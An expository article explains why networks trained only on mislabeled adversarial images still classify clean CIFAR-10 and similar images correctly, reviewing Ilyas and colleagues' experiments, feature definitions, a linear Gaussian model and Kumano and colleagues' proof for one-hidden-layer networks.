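# Why networks trained on mislabeled adversarial images still classify clean images correctly: the theory

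## What happens when a network is trained only on mislabeled adversarial images?

Anyone with access to the internals of a neural network that classifies images can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network misclassifies it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda image that a network classifies correctly until faint noise is added, and then classifies as a wombat. The noise is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied both since the early 2010s, as a security risk and as a puzzle about what networks learn.

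Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, adversarially perturbed every image in a training set, replaced its label with the class the perturbation was designed to make a network predict, and trained a new network from scratch on the result. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with frogs labeled as horses and trucks as cats. The new network nevertheless classified ordinary test photographs correctly far more often than chance. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, call the procedure perturbation learning. It interests theorists because if a network can learn to recognize frogs from noise-like changes to pictures of other things, those changes apparently contain information about frogs.

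### Networks, losses and attacks

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The network computes ten scores from this list, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are millions of adjustable numbers.

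Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the label. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the labeled class nearly all the probability, and large when it gives that class little. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this over many batches of labeled images.

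An attack uses the same calculation with the roles exchanged. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and changes the image. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class t in advance and lowers the loss for the label t, so that the network's prediction moves towards t. In symbols, the attacker looks for

x_adv = the image x′ that minimizes L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

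where x is the original image, L is the loss of the attacked network and ε is the perturbation budget. The double bars stand for Euclidean (L2) length: square the change in each of the 3,072 numbers, add up the squares and take the root.

Projected gradient descent finds an approximate solution. Each step moves the image a fixed distance against the gradient. If the image is then further than ε from the original, the procedure projects it back to the nearest point within that distance. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and took 100 steps of length 0.1. If all 3,072 values in an image change equally, this limit allows each to change by about 0.009, a little more than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

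### One frog, from training set to test

The researchers attack one network, then train a second network on the images the attack produces. The attack might start, for example, with a photograph of a frog from the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

1. The researchers train the first network on the whole clean collection with its correct labels. They used ResNet-50, a common design with 50 layers. The trained network classifies the photograph as a frog.
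2. They choose a target class for the photograph, say "horse".
3. They run projected gradient descent on the pixels. The picture that comes out looks like the same frog, but the first network now classifies it as a horse.
4. They store the perturbed picture with the label "horse" and drop the label "frog". They do the same with every other training image, each with its own target.
5. They give a second network fresh random weights and train it in the ordinary way on the stored pairs alone.
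6. They test the second network on the standard test set: clean photographs, correctly labeled, that neither network has trained on.

Suppose the second network is tested on a clean picture of a frog. The perturbed frog in its training set was labeled "horse", so it can only help the network recognize clean horses and, if anything, makes it less likely to recognize a frog. Almost all the training pictures labeled "frog" showed something else, such as a dog, ship or truck, that the attack had moved towards "frog". The network must therefore have learned to classify the clean frog correctly from the perturbations on those pictures.

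An appendix to *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gives the explanation that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The perturbed frog has visible frog features and invisible horse features. Across the collection, only the invisible features are consistently connected with the labels, so training favors them. Clean photographs of horses also contain the invisible horse features, so the second network classifies those photographs correctly. The invisible features are a conjecture. The evidence for them is the second network's accuracy, since nobody measured them in the frog.

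Two familiar techniques use similar data for other purposes. Adversarial training also trains a network on perturbed images, but it keeps their correct labels and generates new perturbations throughout training to make the network resist attacks. In learning with noisy labels, only some of the labels are wrong, perhaps a fifth, so the network can still learn the classes from the correctly labeled majority, which perturbation learning lacks.

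### Random and deterministic relabeling

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class in two ways and built a training set from each. In the random set, D_rand, they drew the target uniformly from all the classes. The frog might be labeled a horse, a ship or a cat, and since the draw includes the true class, about one image in ten keeps its correct label. Even so, the label is statistically independent of what the original picture shows, so a network that used only the visible objects would have nothing to learn.

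In the deterministic set, D_det, the target is the class that follows the true class in the dataset's numbering, with the last class wrapping round to the first. CIFAR-10 lists dog, frog and horse in that order, so every dog is labeled "frog" and every frog is labeled "horse". The visible content now predicts the label perfectly during training, but this association is wrong for every clean image. A network that learned only this association would classify every clean dog as a frog and every clean frog as a horse, and would score close to zero on the test.

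With random labels, a network could still learn partly from robust, visible features, which is why the researchers wanted both sets. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that an attack can shift even a robust feature slightly towards the target. Random labels leave that feature uncorrelated with the label, so a small shift can create a slight positive correlation. Gabriel Goh measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) and found it small. In the deterministic set, the same feature starts with a strong correlation in the wrong direction, which a small shift cannot reverse, so deterministic relabeling is the harsher test.

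### What the second network scored

The main 2019 results come from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues have since repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), and Kumano and colleagues have repeated it on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small grayscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The table gives accuracy on clean, correctly labeled test images.

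| Experiment | Trained on clean images | Trained on random set | Trained on deterministic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | – | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| Kumano and colleagues, MNIST | – | 92.9% | 38.4% |
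| Kumano and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | – | 54.8% | 25.1% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy, so every CIFAR-10 and MNIST result is well above chance, as is the lowest result, 25.1% on Fashion-MNIST. The deterministic results are the most striking. In one, the second network classified 43.7% of clean images correctly, even though the visible object in every training image was paired with the wrong class.

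Chance accuracy is harder to define for Restricted ImageNet because its nine classes differ in size. They combine 203 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are dogs. If the test images follow the same proportions, a classifier that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%. The second network could not have learned to do this from its labels, since random relabeling makes all nine labels equally common and deterministic relabeling gives the dogs' large share to another class. But an overall accuracy of 64.4% may largely reflect accuracy on dogs, so CIFAR-10 provides clearer evidence.

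The exact percentages depend on the experimental setup. Kumano and colleagues used WideResNet instead of ResNet-50 and obtained 77.1% with random targets, compared with 63.3% in the original 2019 study. They also drew each random target from only the nine wrong classes, so no image kept its correct label. This exclusion cannot explain the higher score, because it makes the visible object slightly misleading. The random and deterministic CIFAR-10 runs in the 2019 study also differ in more than their labels. After searching over settings, the researchers used a learning rate of 0.01 with data augmentation (small random alterations of the training images) for the random set, and 0.1 without augmentation for the deterministic set. The gap between 63.3% and 43.7% is therefore only a rough measure of how much the misleading visible content hurts accuracy, although random targets gave higher accuracy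 in all six rows.

Two further details support the reliability of the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak, because they had no legitimate way to pick the best point. Images held out from the relabeled set also have wrong labels, so accuracy on them does not predict accuracy on clean data. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the second networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected to check whether the field had overfitted to the old one. The networks scored 55% after random relabeling and 44% after deterministic relabeling.

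### A control with a robust first network

To check whether any faint change computed using a good classifier would produce the same result, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with a first network made robust by adversarial training. An attack with a budget of 0.5 lowers the standard network's accuracy from about 95% to zero, but lowers the robust network's only from about 91% to about 71%. An attack on the robust network with the same budget therefore usually fails to reach the target class, and according to the researchers, it adds little to the image that predicts that class.

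The second networks did much worse on these images. Their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images was 25.2% with random relabeling and 5.8% with deterministic relabeling, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% when a standard network was the source. The 5.8% is below chance because the second network had learned to give the visible objects their wrong names. The researchers showed this by relabeling the test set by the same rule as the training set, so that "horse" was the correct answer for a clean image of a frog. The network scored 65.5% on this test. The second network trained on perturbations from a standard network scored only 16.2% on the same test, against 43.7% with the true labels, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations even though the visible objects predicted its training labels perfectly.

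This control rules out the relabeling itself, or some property of the photographs, as the cause of the effect. It shows less about what the successful perturbations contain, because replacing a standard network with a robust one changes both the kind of pattern the attack produces and how often the attack succeeds, and the experiment does not separate the two. The 25.2% accuracy is still above chance. An attack on a robust network has to work through robust features, and in the random set the second network can learn a little from slight shifts in those features.

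### What counts as a feature

So far, "feature" has informally meant something in an image that helps to tell classes apart. Ilyas and colleagues define it formally for a problem with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a single number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution D. Fixing the variance puts features on the same scale, whether they come from large or tiny differences in the pixels.

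- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ. The E stands for the average over the data, so the condition says that the feature correlates with the true label. A feature with a negative correlation becomes useful after a change of sign.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ. The term "inf" stands for the lowest value that y · f(x + δ) can take over all allowed perturbations δ. The feature still correlates with the label after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to every input.
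- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can turn its correlation with the label negative.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) calls the worst-case average in the second definition "robust usefulness." For problems with more than two classes, Crawford and colleagues let a feature return one number per class and measure the number for the true class.

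A made-up example illustrates the definitions. Suppose one input number, u, is +0.01 for every member of class +1 and −0.01 for every member of class −1, and the two classes are equally common. The feature f(x) = 100u then has mean 0 and variance 1, and y · f(x) is always 1, so the feature is as useful as a feature can be. An attacker who may move u by 0.05 can lower y · f(x) to 100 × (0.01 − 0.05) = −4, which strongly indicates the wrong class. Now suppose another input number, v, is +1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1. The feature f(x) = v is just as useful on clean data, but the same attack lowers y · f(x) only from 1 to 0.95. Whether a feature is robust depends on the attacker's budget, and the feature based on u would also be robust if the attacker could move u by only 0.005.

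Standard training rewards a network for using any correlation with the label and does not favor v over u. The central claim of the 2019 account is that networks are vulnerable because they use whatever predicts the label, including patterns that a small change can reverse.

The definitions also describe what the two relabeled sets were supposed to look like. In the random set, the average of y · f(x), with y now the new label, should be

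- above zero if f is useful but non-robust on the original data,
- about zero for every other feature.

In the deterministic set the same average should be

- above zero if f is useful but non-robust on the original data,
- below zero if f is robustly useful on the original data,
- anything at all if f is not useful on the original data, since such a feature cannot help on clean images in any case.

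The researchers could not impose these conditions directly, because nobody has a list of the features of natural photographs. They argued that the attack approximately satisfies them. The perturbation is too small to reverse a robust feature, so robust features still correlate with the original class. But the first network classifies the perturbed image as t, so some of the features it uses must now point to t, and those must be non-robust. This reasoning does not establish whether the same features are useful on clean data, but the second network's test score provides evidence about that.

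The formal definition of a non-robust feature includes some features whose predictive part is entirely robust. Goh pointed out that one can build such a feature by adding a robust, useful part to a brittle, useless part. The sum meets the definition because it correlates with the label and an attacker can flip it. Engstrom and colleagues accept the point but reply that the experiment rules out this case. An attack on such a feature would flip only the useless part. In the deterministic set, the useful part would still be paired with the wrong class, so the second network would have failed on clean images, but it did not.

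### Two hypotheses

The experiment is cited for two claims, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim, called the feature hypothesis, is that adversarial perturbations contain information about classes that generalizes to clean data. It does not cover where this information comes from or how fragile it is. The second network's accuracy supports the hypothesis quite directly, because the new labels in the random set are hardly connected to the images except through the perturbations.

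The stronger non-robust-feature hypothesis holds that this information consists of useful but non-robust features of the data, and that standard networks rely on them to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues argued for this version and concluded that adversarial vulnerability follows from networks' sensitivity to patterns that generalize well. This hypothesis needs more evidence than a good test score. One relevant result is the 43.7% against 16.2% on the deterministic set, where the second network relied more on the perturbations than on visible content that predicted its labels equally well. The two hypotheses often share a name, but the difference matters for the theory because Kumano and colleagues, in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, explicitly do not consider whether the features in perturbations are robust or non-robust.

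Engstrom and colleagues contrast two imaginary worlds, the first of which they take the experiment to rule out. In "World 1", adversarial examples exploit defects of a particular trained network. Suppose that, through some accident of training, the first network gives a large weight to a pattern unrelated to the classes of natural images. An attacker can push its prediction either way by adding or removing a trace of the pattern. A second network trained on the perturbed images would learn to depend on the same pattern and fit its training labels well, but it would fail on clean photographs, where the pattern predicts nothing. In "World 2", the attacker flips patterns that do predict the class on clean images, so a second network that learns those patterns classifies clean images correctly.

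The second networks succeeded, so the perturbations in this experiment cannot all belong to World 1. The researchers say they did not intend the broader claim that "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs." They accept that Nakkiran (2019) demonstrated perturbations that fool one network, do not transfer to others, and give a second network nothing to learn. They also deny that the dataset alone is responsible, since some useful non-robust features might be learnable only by certain network designs.

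### A finding without a proof

Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that the second network succeeds, but did not prove that it had to. Their theorems concern a simplified problem with two Gaussian clouds of data. They describe how vulnerable a classifier is and what robust training changes, but do not cover the second network. The experiment did not show how a gradient computed for a single image can carry information about a whole class, or why a network trained on the perturbed images should learn that information when the perturbation is so much smaller than the rest of the image. Five years later Kumano and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet explained the result theoretically, and offered a first explanation for networks with a single hidden layer.

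## Why would attacking a classifier write class information into an image?

An attack computes each image's perturbation from the first network's weights, which were learned from the whole training set. A perturbation added to one picture of a frog can therefore contain information about thousands of other pictures. That information is hard to identify in a deep network, but for a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give the perturbation exactly and show what a second classifier learns from it.

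### Two clouds of points and an averaging rule

Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is x = yμ + noise. Here μ is a fixed list of d numbers, and the noise adds an independent draw from the standard normal distribution to each coordinate. The classes form two round clouds, centered on μ and −μ. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied this kind of model to compare how many training examples a classifier needs for ordinary accuracy and for robustness. The classifier they analyzed has weights

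w = (1/N) Σ y_k x_k

where the sum runs over the N training examples. Multiplying by y_k turns the examples of class −1 around, so that both clouds lie on top of each other, and the average of the combined cloud is close to μ. The classifier predicts +1 when the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ is positive and −1 when it is negative. (To get the inner product, multiply the two lists coordinate by coordinate and add up the results.) The decision boundary is flat and passes through the origin at a right angle to w.

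Gradient descent does the same thing as averaging when the loss is −y⟨w, x⟩, which is essentially the simple loss Ilyas and colleagues use to introduce their definitions. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is minus the average above, whatever the weights are. Starting from zero, every step adds the same vector, so the weights grow without changing direction, and their length doesn't affect the predictions. The losses people use in practice behave differently, because examples that the network already classifies confidently have little further influence.

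### The perturbation is a sum of the training data

The attacker picks a target class t, either +1 or −1, and lowers the loss −t⟨w, x⟩ by changing x. The gradient with respect to x is −tw. A step of length ε against it gives

perturbation = ε t w/‖w‖

No other change of length ε lowers the loss more, so a single step is the best attack. The formula does not contain the image x, so every input with target +1 receives the same perturbation, and every input with target −1 receives its negative.

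Since w is the average of y_k x_k, the perturbation is a scaled sum of all the labeled training data. In the linear case, a gradient computed for one image can carry information about a whole class because training has already condensed the difference between the classes into w, and the attack adds a scaled copy of w to the image. Kumano and colleagues prove that perturbations in certain neural networks are also weighted sums of training examples.

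### Random labels cancel and perturbations add up

The second classifier trains on the inputs x_n + ε t_n w/‖w‖ with the labels t_n. Under the same averaging rule its weights, called v here, are

v = (1/N) Σ t_n x_n + ε w/‖w‖

The second term simplifies because t_n multiplies a perturbation that already contains t_n, and t_n² = 1. Each example therefore contributes the same vector to this term, regardless of its original class or assigned target.

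The first term contains the original images with their new labels. If the targets are chosen by coin flip, about half the examples of each class enter the sum with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, so the class means nearly cancel, and so does the noise. The remainder has length about √(d/N), which shrinks as the training set grows, while the second term keeps its length ε. With enough examples, v points in almost the same direction as w, and the second classifier makes almost the same predictions as the first.

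Engstrom and colleagues give an example with a single feature, which equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack budget of 0.1. After random relabeling and the attack, the feature is 1.1 for cats labeled "cat", 0.9 for cats labeled "dog", −0.9 for dogs labeled "cat", and −1.1 for dogs labeled "dog". With "cat" counted as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average of label times feature is (1.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1.1)/4 = 0.1. This correlation is small but positive, and a classifier that gives the feature a positive weight will label every clean cat and dog correctly.

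In a two-class problem, a random target is the true class half the time, so a smaller share of the training set is mislabeled than in a ten-class problem. The correct labels do not explain the result, because without perturbations they and the wrong labels would cancel out, and the second classifier would be right 50% of the time on average.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustrative calculation, not results from a published experiment. Let μ have length 3, so each class mean lies 3 units from the ideal boundary, and let d = 1,000 and N = 10,000. A classifier with weights v labels a clean input correctly with probability Φ(⟨v, μ⟩/‖v‖), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

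For the first classifier, w is μ plus leftover noise of length √(1,000/10,000), or about 0.32. The length of w is therefore about √(9 + 0.1) = 3.02, and its inner product with μ is about 9. The ratio of the inner product to the length is 2.98, which gives an accuracy of 99.9%.

For the second classifier with ε = 1, the perturbation term contributes 2.98 to the inner product of v with μ, and the relabeled images contribute nothing on average. The length of v is about √(0.1 + 1) = 1.05, so the ratio of inner product to length is 2.84 and the accuracy is 99.8%. With ε = 0.1, the inner product falls to 0.298 and the length to √(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.33, so the ratio is 0.90 and the accuracy is 82%.

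The same calculation for smaller and larger training sets gives the following accuracies on clean data.

| Training examples | First classifier | Second classifier, ε = 1 | Second classifier, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% |

The effect of the budget depends mainly on its size relative to √(d/N), the length of what remains from the random labels. That length is 1 in the first row, 0.32 in the second and 0.1 in the third. Ten times as many examples barely improve the first classifier, but they can turn a poor second classifier into a good one.

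The 82% accuracy at ε = 0.1 is the middle of a range, with about two out of three random draws of the labels giving between 73% and 88%. Ten thousand randomly chosen labels rarely split evenly between correct and incorrect, and a surplus of either adds a little of μ to v or subtracts a little. At ε = 1, the perturbations are strong enough that the draw hardly matters.

These perturbations are tiny compared with the inputs. A typical input has a length of about 32, almost all of it noise. A perturbation of length 1 changes each coordinate by about 0.03 on average, while the noise in each coordinate has size 1. But the perturbation indicates the class much more clearly than the input it is added to. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is about 0.09 between μ and an input of class +1, and 0.99 between μ and a perturbation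 towards class +1.

In a related experiment, Kumano and colleagues used a two-layer network and two Gaussian classes whose means were +0.3 and −0.3 in each of 100 coordinates, which again puts them 3 units from the origin. They trained the second network on the perturbations without the images. In the linear model this removes the first term of v, so any budget above zero reproduces the first classifier exactly. They used a budget of only 0.01. Agreement between the two networks improved as they added coordinates, and with a budget of zero the second network stayed at about 50%.

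### The attack does not have to succeed

Both budgets in the worked example are far smaller than 3, the distance from a class mean to the boundary. About 2% of the attacks aimed at the other class change the first classifier's prediction at ε = 1, and about 0.05% do at ε = 0.1. The second classifier learns as much from the failed attacks as from the successful ones, because each adds the same vector to the average.

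Ilyas and colleagues' argument for their experiment relied on the attacks succeeding, but in the linear model with random labels they don't have to succeed. The perturbations only need to push in a consistent direction for each target class, and that direction must also separate the classes in clean data. If each perturbation had the same length but its own random direction, the perturbations would average out along with the noise. If they all shared a direction unrelated to μ, the second classifier would learn that direction and do no better than chance on clean inputs.

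Coherent but failed attacks may also explain why the control with a robust first network still gave accuracy above chance with random labels.

The worked example also shows that a second classifier can succeed without any non-robust feature. The first classifier uses one feature, the position of an input along w. When this feature is scaled to variance 1, its average correlation with the label is 0.95, and the worst perturbation of length 1 lowers that only to 0.63, so the feature is robust to perturbations of this size. Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction is a favorable case for robustness. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed two Gaussian classes with noise of any shape and proved that, for a given total variance and their form of attack, a standard classifier is least vulnerable when the noise is the same in all directions. High accuracy after random relabeling supports the feature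 hypothesis, but it cannot by itself establish the non-robust-feature hypothesis, because the cancellation works equally well for robust and non-robust features. Measurements are needed to determine which kind a real network has learned from.

### Flipped labels defeat the simple model

With two classes, deterministic relabeling means that every label flips, so t_n = −y_n. The first term of v no longer cancels. It equals −w, and the whole expression becomes

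v = (ε/‖w‖ − 1) w

If ε is smaller than ‖w‖, which is about 3.02 in the worked example, the factor in front of w is negative and the second classifier assigns the opposite label from the first on every input. Its accuracy on clean data is then about 0.1%. Once ε exceeds 3.02, the accuracy jumps to 99.9%, and no value of ε gives an intermediate accuracy.

At ε = 1, the second classifier beats chance as long as fewer than about two thirds of the labels are wrong. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 52%.

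The success above 3.02 does not resemble the experiment on photographs either. Measured along w, the average training example lies exactly ‖w‖ from the boundary, so a budget of that size moves about half of the examples across it. By then the attack has moved the inputs into the other cloud, and many of the new labels are no longer really wrong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the perturbed frogs still looked like frogs, yet the second network learned to recognize the true classes. The linear model cannot reproduce this because it has a single useful direction, so the attack cannot reverse one feature and leave another intact. It therefore explains only random relabeling.

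### A warning from Gaussian data

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, found that a linear classifier can learn from data that appear almost entirely mislabeled. The data appeared mislabeled because adversarial training perturbed the inputs heavily, while the labels stayed the same. Hayes limited the perturbation in each coordinate rather than its Euclidean length. The class means were +1 and −1 in each of 100 coordinates, so a budget above 1 per coordinate could move a class mean past the boundary. With budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4, the classifier still reached perfect accuracy on clean test data after about ten passes through the training set. With a budget of 10, accuracy was between 80% and 90% for two of the three losses and swung between 0% and 100% during training for the third.

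The cause is that each training step attacks the current weights, which is different from the cancellation in perturbation learning. Suppose one weight should be positive, the class mean in that coordinate is 1 and the attack budget is 1.5. While the weight is positive, the attack outweighs the data, and each step lowers the weight by an amount proportional to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Once the weight turns negative, the attack pushes in the same direction as the data, so the next step raises the weight by an amount proportional to 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Because the weight rises faster than it falls, it is positive at five steps out of six in Hayes's example, and this problem requires only a positive weight. A fixed set of examples, perturbed once by attacking a good classifier, would lack this correction and teach the wrong sign.

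Hayes then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 in the same way. With budgets of about half the brightness range and the full range, its accuracy never rose above 10%, the level of random guessing. A change of half the range can turn any photograph almost uniformly gray, so this is a severe test. Hayes warned against assuming that robustness results on simple data transfer to other datasets.

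The warning also applies to the averaging model. A neural network's gradient differs from one image to the next, so the perturbations aren't guaranteed to be coherent, and a proof for networks has to show that they are.

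## What does the proof for one-hidden-layer networks show?

In their first proof, for networks with one hidden layer, Kumano and colleagues choose conditions under which the trained network, though nonlinear, separates two classes with a flat decision boundary. Attacks on that boundary move every image along the same line, which makes the perturbations coherent, and most of the algebra of the linear model still applies. The usual image datasets do not satisfy these conditions, which also restrict the perturbations to sizes that cannot change the first network's predictions.

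### The network and its training

The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a single number f(x). Its sign is the predicted class, +1 or −1. The formula is

f(x) = Σ a_j φ(⟨w_j, x⟩)

where the sum runs over m hidden neurons. Each neuron takes the inner product of the input with its own weights w_j and applies the leaky ReLU, φ(s) = max(s, γs), which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. Half of the output weights a_j equal +1/√m and the other half equal −1/√m. Training changes only the w_j.

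For an example x with label y, the loss is either the exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)), or the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))). Both keep falling as y f(x) grows but never reach zero, so the weights keep growing throughout training. Their direction converges, however, and the predicted class depends only on that direction. The proof assumes gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and describes the network as training time goes to infinity.

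### Why nearly orthogonal data give a flat boundary

The flat boundary comes from a theorem about ordinary training that Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*. Let R_min and R_max be the lengths of the shortest and longest of the N training inputs, and let p be the largest inner product between two different inputs, ignoring its sign. The theorem requires

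p ≤ γ³ R_min⁴ / (3N R_max²)

If all inputs have the same length R, the right-hand side is γ³R²/(3N). The overlaps of one input with all the others then add up to less than a third of its own squared length. Under this condition, the network assigns any input z to the class given by the sign of

F(z) = Σ λ_n y_n ⟨x_n, z⟩, with 1/(2R_max²) < λ_n < 3/(2γ²R_min²)

F is a linear function of z, so the boundary F(z) = 0 is flat. Every training input appears in the sum with a positive weight λ_n. If the inputs have equal length, the largest weight is at most 3/γ² times the smallest.

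The proof starts from earlier results on where gradient flow ends up. In this setting, the weights converge in direction to a solution of a constrained problem, which is to make the weights as small as possible while keeping y_n f(x_n) at 1 or more for every training example. The optimality conditions for that problem force each neuron's weights to be a sum of training inputs:

w_j = a_j Σ λ_n y_n s_nj x_n

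Here s_nj is the slope of the leaky ReLU when neuron j receives input x_n, either 1 or γ.

When neuron j receives x_n, the term of the sum that contains x_n contributes an amount proportional to the squared length of x_n. The other N − 1 terms each contribute little because the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. The condition on p keeps their total below the contribution from x_n, so the label of x_n determines the sign of every neuron's response to it. Neurons with a positive output weight respond positively to all training inputs of class +1 and negatively to all those of class −1, and the remaining neurons do the opposite.

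The slopes then depend only on the labels, so all the positive neurons have identical weights w₊ and all the negative neurons have identical weights w₋. Write S₊ for the sum of λ_n x_n over class +1 and S₋ for the same sum over class −1. Then

w₊ = (S₊ − γS₋)/√m and w₋ = (S₋ − γS₊)/√m

and the network's output is (√m/2)[φ(⟨w₊, z⟩) − φ(⟨w₋, z⟩)]. The leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, so this difference is positive exactly when ⟨w₊, z⟩ exceeds ⟨w₋, z⟩. That comparison depends only on w₊ − w₋, which is a positive multiple of S₊ − S₋, or Σ λ_n y_n x_n.

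The argument fails for the ordinary ReLU, which sets all negative numbers to zero, because both terms can then be zero over a whole region. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the boundary may not be linear in that case. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) extended part of the analysis from gradient flow to ordinary gradient descent. On nearly orthogonal data, the stable rank of the weights (a smoothed count of the independent directions among the neurons) converges to 1 for the leaky ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU, the paper proves only that the stable rank stays below a constant.

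A flat boundary can also classify poorly. Frei and colleagues describe data in four clusters, with those centered on μ₁ and −μ₁ in one class and those centered on μ₂ and −μ₂ in the other. With enough dimensions, these data are nearly orthogonal, so gradient flow produces a flat boundary, but every flat boundary misclassifies half of new examples. The theorems on perturbation learning establish only that the second network agrees with the first, so on these data it would agree with a network that is right only half the time.

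### The perturbation contains every training label

Let q = Σ λ_n y_n x_n, so that F(z) = ⟨q, z⟩. Kumano and colleagues attack F rather than the network's output f. For an image x_n with target t_n, the best perturbation of length ε is

η_n = ε t_n q/‖q‖

This is the formula from the linear model, with q in place of the plain average w. Training now determines how much each example counts, but the bounds on λ_n ensure that every example still counts.

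The training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so they do not cancel one another in q. The inner product of q with any training input x_n has the sign of y_n, so anyone who has the training images and one perturbation with a known target can recover the label of every image. Kumano and colleagues describe this content as class features. The derivation does not require the labels to follow a pattern, and the formula would be the same if they were assigned at random.

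Attackers normally use the gradient of the network itself. The weights w₊ and w₋ give a gradient proportional to (1 + γ²)S₊ − 2γS₋ at a training image of class +1, and to 2γS₊ − (1 + γ²)S₋ at one of class −1. (The paper's appendix prints a different sign and coefficient for one of the sums, but this does not affect the growth rates it derives.) The perturbation now has two possible directions instead of one, and both are still weighted sums of the training images. When γ is close to 1, the two directions are nearly the same. When γ is small, the gradient at an image of class +1 consists almost entirely of other images of class +1.

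### The second network's boundary

The theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for any assignment of labels, including wrong ones, as long as the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Kumano and colleagues therefore apply it a second time, to the perturbed images x_n + η_n with their new labels t_n. The second network has its own weights, λ′_n, and its decision depends on the sign of

Σ λ′_n t_n ⟨x_n + ε t_n q/‖q‖, z⟩

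As in the linear model, t_n² = 1, so the target disappears from the part that contains the perturbation. Dividing by the sum of the λ′_n, which is positive, gives

G(z) = Σ λ′_n t_n ⟨x_n, z⟩ / Σ λ′_n + ε F(z)/‖q‖

The first term is a weighted average over the original images with their new labels. The second term is the first network's decision function multiplied by a positive number. Wherever the second term is larger in magnitude, both networks predict the same class.

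The second network in this proof drives its training loss to zero, whereas the second classifier in the linear calculation only averaged its examples. The network therefore classifies every perturbed training image by its new label. With random targets and two classes, about half of those labels are wrong. The network memorizes all of them and can still agree with the first network almost everywhere else.

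### Random labels and growing datasets

To find out which term is larger, Kumano and colleagues let the number of images N and the dimension d grow. In their order notation, a quantity is O(g) if it stays below some constant times g, and Θ(g) if it also stays above some smaller positive constant times g. These constants can be very large or very small, which matters when applying the theorem to actual numbers.

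When input coordinates have size Θ(1), the inputs have length Θ(√d), the weights λ_n are Θ(1/d), and q has length Θ(√(N/d)). The largest perturbation budget that keeps the perturbed images nearly orthogonal is Θ(√(d/N)). Suppose a test input z is a sum of all the training images x_n with coefficients of size 1/√N. Then z is weakly correlated with every training image, and each inner product ⟨x_n, z⟩ has size d/√N.

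- In the first term of G, the random targets give these N inner products random signs. Their sum is about √N times a single one, or d, and averaging over N images leaves O(d/N).
- In the second term, if the products y_n⟨x_n, z⟩ mostly have the same sign, F(z) adds up to about N · (1/d) · d/√N = √N. The factor ε/‖q‖ has size d/N, so the term is Θ(d/√N).

The perturbation term is larger by a factor of order √N, so it determines the outcome once the training set is big enough. For random targets, Kumano and colleagues prove that the two networks classify an input the same way with probability at least 99.99% as N and d grow, apart from one group of exceptions.

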